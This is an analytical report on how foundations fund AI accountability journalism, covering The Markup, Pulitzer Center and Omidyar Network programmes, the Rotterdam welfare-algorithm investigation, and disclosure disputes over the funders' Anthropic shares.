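Economists with access to the confidential data later ran a better test. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) found that measurable financial risks, including credit scores, explained most of the racial differences in refusals. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, at least partly because of other risks the economists could not observe. The Markup's result amounts to a gap of nearly 7 points in the example above. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that unequal treatment of similar applicants mattered less than previous research had suggested.

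The Markup's finding is therefore narrower than its headline, *The Secret Bias Hidden In Mortgage-Approval Algorithms*. The newsroom showed that two of the industry's three explanations could not account for the gap, but it could not test the third. It also could not show that software was to blame, because the public data contain only the final decision. The CFPB also withholds the recommendations that automated systems make, and lenders can overrule them. Critics of the lenders might argue that credit scores themselves reflect past discrimination, which is a reason to question how lenders judge risk but does not show that they treat equally qualified people differently.

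Officials nevertheless took up the story quickly. In October 2021 the Justice Department, the CFPB and another regulator launched a joint effort against discriminatory lending, and the CFPB's director, Rohit Chopra, cited The Markup's result. He went further than The Markup had, saying that Black families were 80 percent more likely to be "denied by an algorithm" than white families with similar "financial and credit backgrounds" (*Remarks of Director Rohit Chopra*). The analysis had not covered algorithms' decisions or credit scores. The Markup's *Markup Investigation Cited by Officials in Announcing New Mortgage Discrimination Enforcement* (2021) reported that the only case officials announced that day concerned a bank accused of favouring white neighbourhoods in Memphis with its services.

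The Markup's *Legislators, Regulators Call for Additional Scrutiny of Mortgage-Lending Industry After Markup Investigation* (2021) lists other reactions. More than 160 outlets had carried the story, and Minnesota's attorney general warned lenders to expect investigations. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy about half of American mortgages, said their software would start to count on-time rent payments in applicants' favour. They announced this after reporters had asked about their algorithms, which suggests but does not prove a connection. The article ended with a request for donations that said "We don't only investigate technology. We instigate change," so The Markup was presenting reform as a reason to give two years after the fight over whether it should be a cause.

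### After the launch money

The Markup promised not to track its readers, which ruled out most online advertising and left the staff with little information about who read the stories and might donate. Foundations remained an important source of income. In September 2021 The Markup announced $2.5 million from Ford for investigations and for ways to measure its audience without invading people's privacy. By then it had raised almost $10 million since it began publishing, though it did not say whether this included instalments of earlier pledges. Ford's Lori McGlinchey praised the outlet for investigating technology's effects on society and said that new technologies too often worsen inequality. A donor with that view had no need to influence stories, because The Markup was already covering the subject.

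Sisi Wei, the former head of an organisation for journalists who work with data and code, replaced Angwin as editor-in-chief in August 2022. Wei told Nieman Lab (2022) that covering technology also meant covering labour, climate change, health care, criminal justice and immigration. Angwin left in February 2023. In a farewell letter to readers (The Markup, 2023), she wrote that when resources are limited, the most important decision is which topic to investigate.

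The Markup, which began with $23 million, stopped being an independent organisation in April 2024, when it was taken over by CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California's government and politics. The Markup had been publishing for just over four years, about as long as Angwin had expected the launch money to last. The match is partly a coincidence, since the newsroom had spent money for well over a year before its first story and had later raised millions more.

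By January 2026, The Markup publicly listed 33 supporters, including five of the ten foundations in the 2023 commitment: Ford, Heising-Simons, MacArthur, Omidyar Network and Open Society. The list has no amounts or dates and still includes the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which gave its seed grant in 2018, so many of the others may also have stopped giving. Three supporters are technology companies, although Angwin promised in 2018 to take no corporate money. Two of them, the search engine DuckDuckGo and the encrypted email service ProtonMail, compete with Google by promising more privacy, so they could gain from critical reporting on Google's use of data.

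The Markup's beat has survived inside CalMatters, with more attention to California. In April 2025, for example, the two newsrooms reported that the state's public health-insurance marketplace had sent visitors' sensitive health information to LinkedIn. A focus on California is less limiting in this field than in most others, because many of the largest technology companies are based there and the state often regulates them first. But a newsroom with that focus has less reason to analyse mortgages in Chicago or Memphis, and its technology reporters must compete for money with colleagues who cover schools, housing and the legislature.

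Angwin had hoped that other newsrooms would copy The Markup's way of working, and its published code and methods make that possible. But each new investigation still takes months of work, which a donor can fund without founding another institution by paying individual reporters at existing newsrooms.

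## Fellowships, residencies and project grants for reporters

Paying individual reporters costs far less than founding a newsroom. The Markup launched with $23 million, enough to fund 460 of the $50,000 residencies that Omidyar Network gives to freelance journalists. A foundation can also end its grants to individual reporters without closing a newsroom.

Besides the residencies, Omidyar Network runs the Tech Journalism Fund, which pays the costs of individual stories. The Pulitzer Center offers fellowships with money from several foundations. In all three programmes, the outlet that publishes a story also edits it, so the funder influences the reporting mainly by choosing whom to pay.

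### The Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network

The Pulitzer Center launched its AI Accountability Network in March 2022 to "expand the field of algorithmic accountability reporting" (*Fellowship Opportunity*, 2022). The network's main programme is a ten-month fellowship. The first four cohorts had 35 fellows, who reported in 29 countries, and nine more started in September 2026.

In May 2026 the Pulitzer Center (2026) listed the network's main funders as MacArthur, Ford, Open Society, Omidyar Network, Humanity AI, the Park Foundation and Luminate, which the Omidyars also founded. By September it no longer listed Open Society. Reporters apply to the Center, not to these foundations, and its editors assess the proposals.

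Hundreds of people apply for eight to ten places. The Pulitzer Center values a record of in-depth reporting more than experience with AI. Each applicant describes a specific investigation in 500 words, including early findings, hypotheses, data sources and methods. The application must also include a budget, three published stories, references, and a letter from an outlet that would publish the work. The letter requirement gives newsrooms some say in the selection, since a reporter can't complete the application without an editor's interest.

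Fellows receive up to $25,000 in three payments. Of this, $20,000 is for reporting and $5,000 is for events and other outreach. Freelancers may take up to a third of the total as pay, or about $830 a month over the ten months, and newsrooms must keep paying their staff. The money therefore mainly buys documents, travel and data analysis, and the fellowship suits people who already have an income.

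The host newsroom edits the story and takes full legal responsibility for it. Fellows can ask the Center's editors for advice, but the Center promises them "total editorial independence". Lawyers at the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press offered to vet the first ten fellows' stories for free to reduce the risk of lawsuits, according to its *RCFP and Pulitzer Center launch partnership to support journalists reporting on AI*. The call sets no rule on crediting the Center, but it requires fellows to share their methods so that other newsrooms can repeat the work.

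Since 2026, fellows have also had to carry out an "impact plan" to get their findings to people who can use them. They might print a pamphlet for a library, work with online video makers, or bring officials, companies and campaigners together. The Center also planned workshops where fellows and civil society groups would discuss how to hold the makers of AI systems accountable.

This brings the programme closer to the line Julia Angwin drew at The Markup between a publication and a cause. Applicants must submit a first version of the plan with their proposal, before they know what they will find. A reporter who has promised to inform an algorithm's victims may find it awkward to conclude that the algorithm works fairly well, though a plan to share results with the public doesn't require them to be bad.

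### Omidyar Network's Reporters in Residence

The residency pays each reporter $8,000 a month for six months of their time, plus $2,000 for travel. At that rate, the nine residents of 2026 cost Omidyar Network $450,000 in total, twice the maximum that the nine new Pulitzer fellows can receive together.

Omidyar Network chooses the residents itself. Its *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)* invited applications from freelancers with at least five years of published work and permission to work in the United States. Applicants submitted three published pieces and a statement of under 1,000 words about the stories they wanted to cover. The foundation expected to interview about a tenth of them. It had planned for up to five residents but took nine.

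Residents find their own outlets and should publish about one piece a month. Omidyar Network says it has "no editorial discretion" over their work, and the editors who buy the stories can reject or change them. But residents have much more contact with their funder than Pulitzer fellows do with theirs. They check in with Omidyar's staff about twice a month, attend at least one gathering, and can draw on its network of grantees and partners. These contacts are useful to a freelancer on a deadline, but they make it more likely that the experts in a story will be people the foundation already supports.

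The call sets no rule on crediting the foundation, and a dispute in November 2026 showed why one might be useful. Jasmine Sun, one of that year's residents, published an essay in The New York Times about a year of conversations with Anthropic employees. It appeared on the day the company priced its shares for its stock market debut. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a report by the American blog ZeroHedge, the essay did not disclose that Sun had received $50,000 from Omidyar Network, an investor in Anthropic.

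Omidyar Network replied that residents have full editorial autonomy. There is no direct evidence that the funder influenced the essay, and the residency had ended by mid-July. But if Sun spent a year on the interviews, some of that year overlapped with the residency, so readers had good reason to want to know about the money.

### The Tech Journalism Fund

When Omidyar Network launched its newer programme, the Tech Journalism Fund, in October 2025, it required every published piece to acknowledge the Fund's support publicly (Omidyar Network, 2025). Residents receive at least twice as much money but face no similar written rule, which is odd because the same director, Alexis Krieg, manages both programmes.

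The Fund gives $5,000 to $25,000 for a single demanding project. Staff reporters, freelancers, editors and teams based in the United States can apply. They submit a detailed budget, which can include travel, fact-checking, records requests and pay for reporting time. Omidyar Network reviews the proposals, promises editorial independence and leaves the editing to the outlet.

The foundation had to set dates for its early decisions because so many people inquired at first. It now accepts proposals all year and aims to answer within 30 days. It also promised to list the published stories on the Fund's web page, which would let outsiders compare them with its priorities. The list was still empty in December 2025, when the first decisions were only just due.

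### How the calls steer reporters

Applicants to the Fund may propose anything about technology and society, but Omidyar Network's *Tech Journalism Fund* gives priority to four areas:

- laws and policy proposals on AI and the technology industry
- investigations of the companies, people and ideas that shape the industry
- AI's impact on children, young people and families
- how workers, unions and employers deal with AI at work

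Stories about children and workers will usually cover effects that people can already observe, so they tend to fit the present-harm framing. The other two areas allow either framing. For example, a reporter could propose a story about a bill that would make companies test for catastrophic risks, or about whether executives believe their own warnings of extinction. A story about AI in drug discovery would not obviously fit any of the four areas.

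The selection effect begins before the foundation picks anyone, because a freelancer who needs $20,000 reads the foundation's list of topics and thinks of a story that matches it. Reporters who win grants can then spend longer on their stories than competitors without one, and some rejected applicants will pursue the ideas they developed for the application.

The residency's subjects have changed with Omidyar Network's priorities. For the first class, in 2023, the foundation asked for reporters passionate about economic issues and chose three freelancers who all covered labour: Bryce Covert, Kim Kelly and Edward Ongweso Jr. It was then trying to change how American capitalism works, and the team responsible for that goal still ran the programme in 2024. After a change of strategy, the foundation told applicants for winter 2025 that the programme would change "as we evolve our mission and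 focus", and the programme turned to digital technology. The foundation gave its own strategy as the reason, though the AI boom might have led any journalism programme in the same direction.

Covert had written in favour of paid parental leave and support for child care, and had pointed to other places that provide them. Krieg openly stated the stipend's purpose in Inside Philanthropy's *Omidyar's Latest Effort to "Reimagine Capitalism"*: "Putting those ideas out there and mainstreaming them is really important." Omidyar Network didn't need to tell Covert what to write, because it had read her work before choosing her. But she was already writing such articles, so the stipend may have paid partly for work she would have done anyway, and may have changed the news less than Omidyar Network hoped.

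The Pulitzer Center's language has become more pointed. In its 2025 call, it complained that citizens have little insight into who profits from AI systems "and who gets hurt" (Pulitzer Center, 2025). The 2026 call mentioned opportunities as well as harms. But when the Center introduced its new fellows that September, in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, it accused large technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking and pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". It contrasted those narratives with AI's "real and current impact".

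That comes close to taking a side between the two framings. The fellows applied before the Center published it, so it can't have influenced their proposals. But future applicants can read it, and a reporter with a well-researched plan to investigate loss of human control could reasonably conclude that another funder would be more likely to support the project.

Omidyar Network (2026) announced what each of that year's nine residents would cover. The table sorts the subjects by the framing they fit best.

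| Resident | Announced subject | Closest framing |
|---|---|---|
| Aaron Mok | Hidden labour and gig work behind AI | Present-harm |
| Varsha Bansal | Human costs of AI for vulnerable people | Present-harm |
| Sonari Glinton | Algorithms and racial and economic disparities | Present-harm |
| Marty Swant | Antitrust cases and other oversight of large technology companies | Present-harm |
| Sylvia Varnham O'Regan | Technology companies' influence on policy | Present-harm |
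| Issie Lapowsky | AI's effects on society and how people exercise power | Present-harm, but broad |
| Lee V. Gaines | AI in schools and universities | Unclear |
| Jasmine Sun | Communities and values within the AI industry | Unclear |
| Sharon Weinberger | The Pentagon's relationship with Silicon Valley | Unclear |

Six of the nine subjects fit the present-harm framing, and none clearly fits the catastrophic-risk framing. This count relies on the funder's short descriptions, and published stories can differ from them. Sun's essay, for instance, was about what Anthropic's employees believe about AI safety.

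The programme also does not exclude people who worry about catastrophe. An opportunities board of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members see AI as a threat to humanity's survival, listed *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)* under "Global catastrophic risks". Past residents include Garrison Lovely, who writes about such risks.

The two organisations also draw on some of the same people. Bansal was one of the Pulitzer Center's first AI fellows in 2022. Mok used to be a researcher at TechEquity, the campaign group that later won a grant from Humanity AI. Reporters who have had support from one funder have published work to show the next, so a few early funding choices can affect who covers the subject for years.

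Omidyar Network said applications for its Reporters in Residence Program should reopen in October 2026. The foundation appears not to have announced a new class by early December.

### Rotterdam's welfare algorithm

One of the first investigations that the Pulitzer Center's network supported was into a computer model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam had used to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to check for breaches of the rules. Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch nonprofit newsroom, and the American technology magazine WIRED published their findings in March 2023. WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) credits the network and the Eyebeam Center for the Future of Journalism with supporting the reporting.

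The grant helped the project but can't have started it, because Lighthouse had been working on it for two years and the network was only a year old. This is typical of a programme that asks applicants for early findings, since it favours stories already under way.

The reporters wanted the model, the code that produced it, and the data it was trained on. They made more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination*, 2023). Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam agreed to share its code. The city handed over the model later, when it faced possible court action.

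Rotterdam refused to release the data for privacy reasons and sent summary charts instead. The reporters discovered that the chart file also contained the underlying records of 12,707 people, which the city had disclosed by accident. The records included no names, phone numbers or postcodes, but they covered intimate matters such as relationships. After consulting lawyers and privacy experts, Lighthouse Reports decided to use the records and delete them after publication.

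The consulting firm Accenture had helped build the first version of the model in 2017. The model was trained on past investigations. Investigators had found a breach of the rules in about half of them, including honest mistakes as well as fraud. The model used 500 decision trees to combine 315 pieces of information about each person into a score between 0 and 1. Each tree applied up to nine tests, such as whether the person was a woman, and corrected errors in the earlier trees' results. The city then ranked everyone by score and selected about 1,000 people a year from the top.

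Some of the inputs were strange, including the length of a person's last relationship and 54 subjective judgements by caseworkers. When caseworkers wrote a general comment, the model recorded only that they had written one, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results".

Lighthouse ran two kinds of test. It began by comparing real groups in the data, such as men and women, to see whether the model marked the same share of each as high risk. In symbols, the shares are equal if

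P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0)

where d = 1 means that the model marks a person as high risk and G shows which group the person belongs to. "High risk" meant a score in the top 10 percent. But a gap between men and women could be due to something else, such as a difference in age. So the reporters also made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and left everything else alone. The condition is then

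P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

where C stands for all the other characteristics. Any gap that remains must come from how the model treats gender itself.

The tests found large differences:

| Comparison | How many times as likely to be marked high risk |
|---|---|
| Poor Dutch compared with good Dutch, all else equal | 2.2 |
| Parents compared with people without children | Just over 2 |
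| People with money problems compared with others | More than 2 |
| Women compared with men | 1.25 |
| A migrant mother compared with a single Dutch man | More than 5 |

The results for parents show why the reporters needed both tests. When they changed only whether people had a child, parents exceeded their expected share of the high-risk group by just 9 percent. Most of the gap between real parents and other people therefore came from characteristics that go along with having children.

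Several small effects could add up. WIRED started with a typical 30-year-old man on welfare, who ranked 16,815th on a list of about 30,000, where higher numbers meant greater risk. Changing his profile to that of a single mother of two with money problems raised the rank by 11,902 places, well past the 27,000 cut-off for a possible investigation.

Age affected the risk scores most, and younger people got higher scores. But the data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of the same size would have had about 880, so the scores for the age group rated riskiest were based on very little evidence.

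WIRED's article said that the system discriminated by ethnicity, which the model did not use directly. The evidence is mainly the effect of language on who was rated high risk. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that using language to select people as high risk amounts to indirect discrimination by origin. But the pattern was not the same for all migrants, since people who spoke Turkish were less likely than average to be in the high-risk group.

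Lighthouse knew how the model calculated its scores, but Rotterdam would not reveal which people in the data had broken the rules. ProPublica had the equivalent information for "Machine Bias", because it knew which defendants the police had rearrested, but it did not know how COMPAS calculated its scores. Without data on who had broken the rules, Lighthouse could show that the model picked some groups more often, but not that it was wrong about them more often. If young parents did break the rules more than others, even an accurate model would have selected more of them. Lighthouse acknowledged this, and added that recorded breaches might reflect where the city had looked hardest.

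The model's overall accuracy was poor, though perhaps not as poor as the articles suggested. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the work, called it "essentially random guessing". The city's own evaluation had found it 50 percent better than choosing at random. About 21 percent of the people officials checked at random had broken a rule. If the city's figure refers to this rate, the model would have raised it to about 32 percent. That would be a real improvement, but about two-thirds of the people selected would still have done nothing wrong.

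Officials had acted well before the story appeared. The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had warned in *gekleurde technologie* that the welfare algorithm could produce biased results. Members of the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the Tweede Kamer (2021), questioned the government about the report, and Rotterdam stopped using the model that year. When Lighthouse presented its results, the city accepted the overall findings and welcomed the chance to learn from them. It said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It was working on a replacement but would not share the details.

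By the end of June 2023, less than four months after publication, Rotterdam had paused work on the replacement. The timing suggests the investigation may have contributed, but the city did not credit it in its letter to councillors, *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023), and the national privacy regulator was asking about the model around the same time.

In the same letter, the city denied that an algorithm had branded people as fraudsters, saying the model only selected people for a routine conversation about whether their benefits were still correct. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Een pakkans van 100%* (2023) added that fraud investigations start from reports about a person or from matching records with other agencies. This fairly corrects some of the coverage, although the project was called "Analytics Uitkeringsfraude", or welfare-fraud analytics. Lighthouse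 reported that some people the model selected had faced home visits in which officials searched laundry and counted toothbrushes.

Auditors had already identified the problem. The investigation's clearest achievement was to show the public in detail how such a model works, including which characteristics raised a person's score and by how much. Lighthouse Reports later examined welfare algorithms in other European countries and Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair one.

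### Training other journalists, and judging the results

The Pulitzer Center also tries to reach reporters outside its fellowships. Its AI Spotlight Series offers free online courses for journalists on any beat, from introductory webinars to intensive workshops, and has a separate course for editors. The AI reporter Karen Hao led the series when it began. The Center now offers it in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Indonesian. *Reporting On (and With) Artificial Intelligence* (2024) collects fellows' methods for other reporters to use.

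According to the Pulitzer Center, the courses teach reporters to avoid "both hype and unnecessary alarmism". Its executive editor, Marina Walker Guevara, said in an interview published by the network's funder that misleading headlines either exaggerate AI's benefits or cause unnecessary alarm about its threats (*Q&A With Open Society Foundations*, 2024). Few journalists would object to that as a general rule, but people who take the risk of extinction from AI seriously and people who don't disagree about which alarm is unnecessary. A course can pass on its teachers' answer to far more reporters than a ten-month fellowship can.

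Most of the public evidence about what these programmes achieve comes from the organisations that run them. Omidyar Network cites the dozens of stories its residents have published and the well-known outlets that ran them. The Pulitzer Center reports more specific results. Meta removed 14 Instagram profiles that contained AI-made sexual images of children after the Brazilian outlet Núcleo reported on them. A shareholder sued the dating-app company Match Group after an 18-month investigation with The Markup. The Center also says that fellows' work led to new legislation in Brazil.

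Outsiders can check such events, but the Center chose them as successes, and a lawsuit doesn't prove its allegations. In the interview, Walker Guevara presented the Rotterdam work as an example of "powerful results" without mentioning that the city had stopped using the model in 2021, more than a year before publication.

A better test would compare the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If most of them published similar investigations anyway, the grants mainly helped with newsrooms' costs. The grants made new reporting possible if most of those applicants dropped their projects. The Center has hundreds of detailed proposals from each round, so it could make this comparison at little expense.

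## Grants to established newsrooms and the foundations' own investments

A foundation can also pay an established newspaper or news agency to cover a subject for a year or more. The newsroom then picks the reporters, whereas Omidyar Network picks them itself when it awards residencies. The foundation still decides which subjects to fund. The stories reach an audience that a new outlet would need years to build.

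Some foundations that fund reporting on AI have also bought shares in Anthropic, an AI company, so they have a financial interest in the industry their grantees cover.

### The Guardian's "Reworked"

In February 2026 the Guardian, a British newspaper with a large American operation, launched "Reworked", a year-long series on AI and work. InPublishing's *The Guardian launches year-long reporting initiative exploring AI, work and power* describes its coverage of Amazon warehouses, hospitals, docks, offices and Hollywood writers' rooms, where AI increasingly affects schedules, pay, promotion and discipline. The series has its own editor, Samantha Oltman, who used to run the technology site Recode.

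Part of the money comes from theguardian.org, an American charity that supports journalism, "in partnership with" Omidyar Network. US tax rules make it easier for a foundation to give to a charity than to a company, so newspapers often set up or work with charities. Theguardian.org is legally separate from the Guardian, but its executive director, Nicole Kotzen, is also the Guardian's senior vice-president of development, a fundraising role. The Guardian did not say in its announcement how much Omidyar was paying or what share of the costs this covered.

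"Reworked" closely fits the present-harm framing. The Guardian promised to focus on workers instead of "tech executives or abstract forecasts", and Oltman contrasted workers' experiences with "the hype and anxiety around AI". The newspaper also said it would report successes, so reporters are free to write about AI systems that have made jobs better.

The Guardian and its funder described the subject of the series in almost the same words. The Guardian said the series would examine who has the power to decide how employers use AI tools, and whose interests the tools serve. In the same announcement, Michele Jawando, then Omidyar Network's president, said the AI revolution was about "who gets to decide how these tools reshape work, and whose interests they serve".

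This doesn't prove that Omidyar wrote the brief, because press offices often coordinate joint announcements and critics of the technology industry commonly ask this question. But the two organisations clearly agreed on what mattered before the series began, and Omidyar had made AI at work one of the four priorities of its Tech Journalism Fund four months earlier. The Guardian already reported on how technology affects people, so the grant may have paid for more reporting on a subject the paper would have covered anyway.

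### The Associated Press

Omidyar Network also funds AI coverage at the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency whose stories are published around the world. Editor & Publisher's *AP to launch AI training program, coverage expansion with 2 new grants* reported that Omidyar and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation would pay for more reporting on AI and for training other newsrooms to cover it. In early 2026, AP confirmed the Omidyar funding in a notice at the end of a story and said that AP alone was responsible for the content.

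Before 2017, the Associated Press had accepted grants only from the Knight Foundation. It later had 16 funders, including the Howard Hughes Medical Institute for health and science coverage and the Lilly Endowment for religion coverage. The Pulitzer Center paid for "Tracked", a series on how AI affects ordinary people.

In a published explanation of its rules, AP calls its editorial control "non-negotiable". It says it starts from its own priorities, then looks for foundations that fund those areas and checks whether each one respects editorial independence. This order is a safeguard that freelancers who apply to the Tech Journalism Fund lack, because they start from the funder's list of topics.

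AP also explains why foundations fund journalism: "Media casts a bright light on areas in which they are interested." The Walton Family Foundation, for instance, funded investigations of oceans and fisheries.

### The Anthropic shares

In early 2024 three foundations bought shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The shares had belonged to FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. According to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*, Ford committed $5 million, Omidyar Network $1.5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million. ImpactAlpha, a news site about investing for social benefit, disclosed that Omidyar and Ford had sponsored some of its projects and that Ford was one of its investors.

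Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it had bought just under 50,000 shares "alongside" Ford and Nathan Cummings, which sounds like a total for all three. ImpactAlpha, however, gave the total as just under 250,000.

The smaller figure, 50,000 shares, is almost certainly Omidyar's part of the foundations' 250,000. FTX sold nearly 30 million shares in the same auction for $884 million, or about $30 each. At that price, the foundations' $7.5 million would have bought 250,000 shares, and Omidyar's $1.5 million would have bought 50,000 of them. If the foundations had received only 50,000 shares between them, they would have paid $150 a share, five times as much as the other buyers.

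The foundations wanted influence as well as a financial return. Mike Kubzansky, then Omidyar's chief executive, said their main request was for workers to have a say when companies introduce AI. So Omidyar was pursuing the same cause as a shareholder that it later paid the Guardian to cover. All three foundations said they were prepared to sell if Anthropic failed to live up to its stated values. A couple of other foundations dropped out because they doubted the purchase would do any good. Kubzansky recalled them asking why a company with so much money needed theirs.

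The commentators Lyel Resner and Wilneida Negrón acknowledged in ImpactAlpha's *How impact investments in Anthropic can strengthen responsible innovation in tech* that the foundations' small stake carried no specific governance rights, but hoped that the foundations might "punch above their weight". Their votes will give them little influence. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, a company belonging to the co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A separate trust elects a majority of the board.

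Anthropic left the share price blank in that filing. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported the price on 18 November, the day before trading was due to begin. Anthropic appears to have split each old share into ten new ones during 2026, so Omidyar's 50,000 old shares would probably be worth about $41.5 million at that price. Without a split, they would be worth about $4 million.

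Three figures point to a split:

- Investors paid $589.01 a share in May 2026, according to Forge Global's *anthropic stock*.
- Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported in October that each founder held about 240 million shares. That implies a price of about $58, a tenth of the May price.
- Without a split, the nearly 30 million shares in the FTX auction would have been worth only about $2.5 billion at the November price. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, put the possible gains for buyers of FTX's shares far higher.

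Anthropic's share price has risen quickly since then. It was $119.68 on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). The table assumes a ten-for-one split and no sales by the foundations.

| Foundation | Paid in 2024 | Estimated shares after the split | Value at $83 | Value at $119.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | $5 million | 1.67 million | $138 million | $199 million |
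| Omidyar Network | $1.5 million | 0.5 million | $41 million | $60 million |
| Nathan Cummings | $1 million | 0.33 million | $28 million | $40 million |
| Total | $7.5 million | 2.5 million | $207 million | $299 million |

The three foundations do not appear to have said publicly whether they still own the shares. Omidyar Network presents the purchase on its website as an example of responsible investing, but describes it in the past tense. If it kept all its shares, its investment had grown nearly 28-fold by the time Anthropic went public. That would be a pre-tax profit of about $40 million, enough to pay for 800 of its $50,000 reporter residencies.

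A shareholder gains when Anthropic does well, so it has a reason to welcome favorable stories about the company or critical ones about its rivals. This incentive is probably weak for Ford, because even $199 million is little more than 1 percent of its $16 billion endowment, and a private foundation must use its gains for charitable purposes. The stake matters more to Omidyar's AI work. AP reported in early 2026 that Omidyar had built a $30 million portfolio in generative AI over recent years, which is less than its Anthropic shares would have been worth that November.

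### The complaint about the Guardian

In April 2026 the Daily Caller News Foundation, the nonprofit sister organisation of a conservative American news site, accused the Guardian of a possible conflict of interest. *The Guardian’s Funding Relationship With Liberal Group Omidyar Raises Conflict Of Interest* says the Guardian launched "Reworked" without telling readers about Omidyar's Anthropic shares and added a notice later. The notice mentions the 2024 purchase but not the size of the stake, and says a "strict firewall" separates the newspaper's income from its editorial decisions.

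The article quotes critics from two conservative groups, which it introduces as media watchdogs without mentioning their politics. Michael Morris of the Media Research Center, which campaigns against what it considers liberal bias in the news, called a failure to disclose such conflicts "a clear violation of journalistic ethics". Michael Chamberlain, who directs the watchdog Protect the Public's Trust, complained of "far-left billionaires" who pay journalists to control narratives.

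The Guardian replied that the series was "fully and completely editorially independent from its funding sources". Omidyar Network pointed the Daily Caller News Foundation to its public guidance on funding independent journalism and to the Guardian's statement that Guardian journalists commission and produce the work. Neither quoted reply explains why the notice came late.

The critics are right about disclosure. Omidyar had announced the purchase almost two years before the series began, so the Guardian could easily have told readers at the launch. By adding the notice, the newspaper in effect accepted that the information was relevant. The amount was also worth including, because at the price investors paid in May, a month after the complaint, Omidyar's original $1.5 million stake would have been worth about $29 million.

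The suggestion that Omidyar shaped the reporting has much less support. The Daily Caller News Foundation did not identify any story in the series that favoured Anthropic, or any that the Guardian changed or dropped. It also wrongly stated that Omidyar Network was founded in 2024, rather than 2004.

The two suspicions also assume opposite motives, since an investor in Anthropic would want coverage that helps AI companies and a left-wing donor might want coverage that is hard on them. A year of stories about employers using AI against their workers would, if anything, hurt a company that sells AI to employers. Omidyar could still have influenced the series for political reasons, but its shares are not evidence of that.

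The case for disclosure was stronger for Jasmine Sun's New York Times essay than for "Reworked", because the essay was about Anthropic and "Reworked" is about work in general.

Conservatives were criticizing these donors before the Anthropic purchase. *Omidyar's Political Machine* (2022), published by the conservative think tank Capital Research Center, described Omidyar's foundations and companies as a "nexus" that directs his wealth to liberal causes. It listed $1.4 million for the Poynter Institute, which runs the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and over $19 million for the Sunlight Foundation, which campaigned for openness in politics. The Daily Caller News Foundation made a similar point about Open Society, which funded a trust that bought nearly two dozen local newspapers. The trust denied using Open Society's money for the purchases.

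AP, which receives money from Omidyar Network, calls the network "left-leaning". The think tank was also right that Omidyar's private company can keep its finances secret.

The think tank's evidence of bias in the journalism is weaker. It cites a 2013 analysis in which PolitiFact gave its worst rating to Republicans' statements three times as often as to Democrats'. That could mean the fact-checkers were unfair, that they chose different kinds of statements from each party, or that Republicans made more false claims that year. The think tank also recounts how the journalist Glenn Greenwald left The Intercept, which Omidyar funded, after its editors refused to publish an article critical of Joe Biden. But it concedes that Omidyar's role, if any, is unclear.

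### What a firewall blocks

A firewall can stop the crudest kinds of interference. If the Guardian keeps to its rule, Omidyar can't order a story about one of Anthropic's competitors, read a draft or delay an article that might hurt the share price. A public rule also gives reporters something to cite when a funder asks for a favour. No such request has come to light at the Guardian or AP, which is mildly reassuring, although neither funders nor newsrooms would have much reason to publicise one.

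Funders can influence the choice of subject because it is made before the firewall takes effect. The Guardian and its funders had settled on AI and work before Oltman assigned the first "Reworked" story. AP starts from its own priorities, which reduces this influence but can't remove it. If an agency wants to improve its coverage of ten subjects and finds donors for three, the donors have largely determined which three will grow, even though its editors chose all ten. The agency can correct the imbalance only by moving its own money to the other seven.

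This selection effect isn't necessarily bad for readers. If a grant pays for extra reporters, the newsroom may cover the funded subject better without cutting anything else. Other coverage is more likely to suffer when a newsroom moves experienced staff to the funded subject and doesn't replace them.

The hope that a grant will be renewed is harder to guard against. "Reworked" is due to last a year, so anyone who wants it to continue will soon have to think about who will pay. The editors know what Omidyar cares about because Jawando said it at the launch, so they can tell without instructions which stories would look good in an application for a second year.

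How much this matters depends largely on how easily the newsroom could do without the money. The Markup could not have replaced Craig Newmark's gift. The Guardian has many other sources of income and would survive losing one grant, though the series that grant funds might not. Readers could judge this better if newspapers published the amount of each grant and the share of a project's costs it covers.

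Self-censorship leaves the least evidence. A reporter may avoid a story about a funder, or write a gentler one, without anyone suggesting it. Signs of this may appear in a newsroom's coverage of its own donors.

AP's early 2026 story about Omidyar Network is an example. It reported that Jawando would replace Kubzansky as chief executive, and quoted only the two of them, both praising the organisation's work. The story also discussed the Trump administration's retaliation against Anthropic for refusing to allow unrestricted military use of its AI. AP disclosed that Omidyar funds its AI coverage, but not that Omidyar had bought Anthropic shares.

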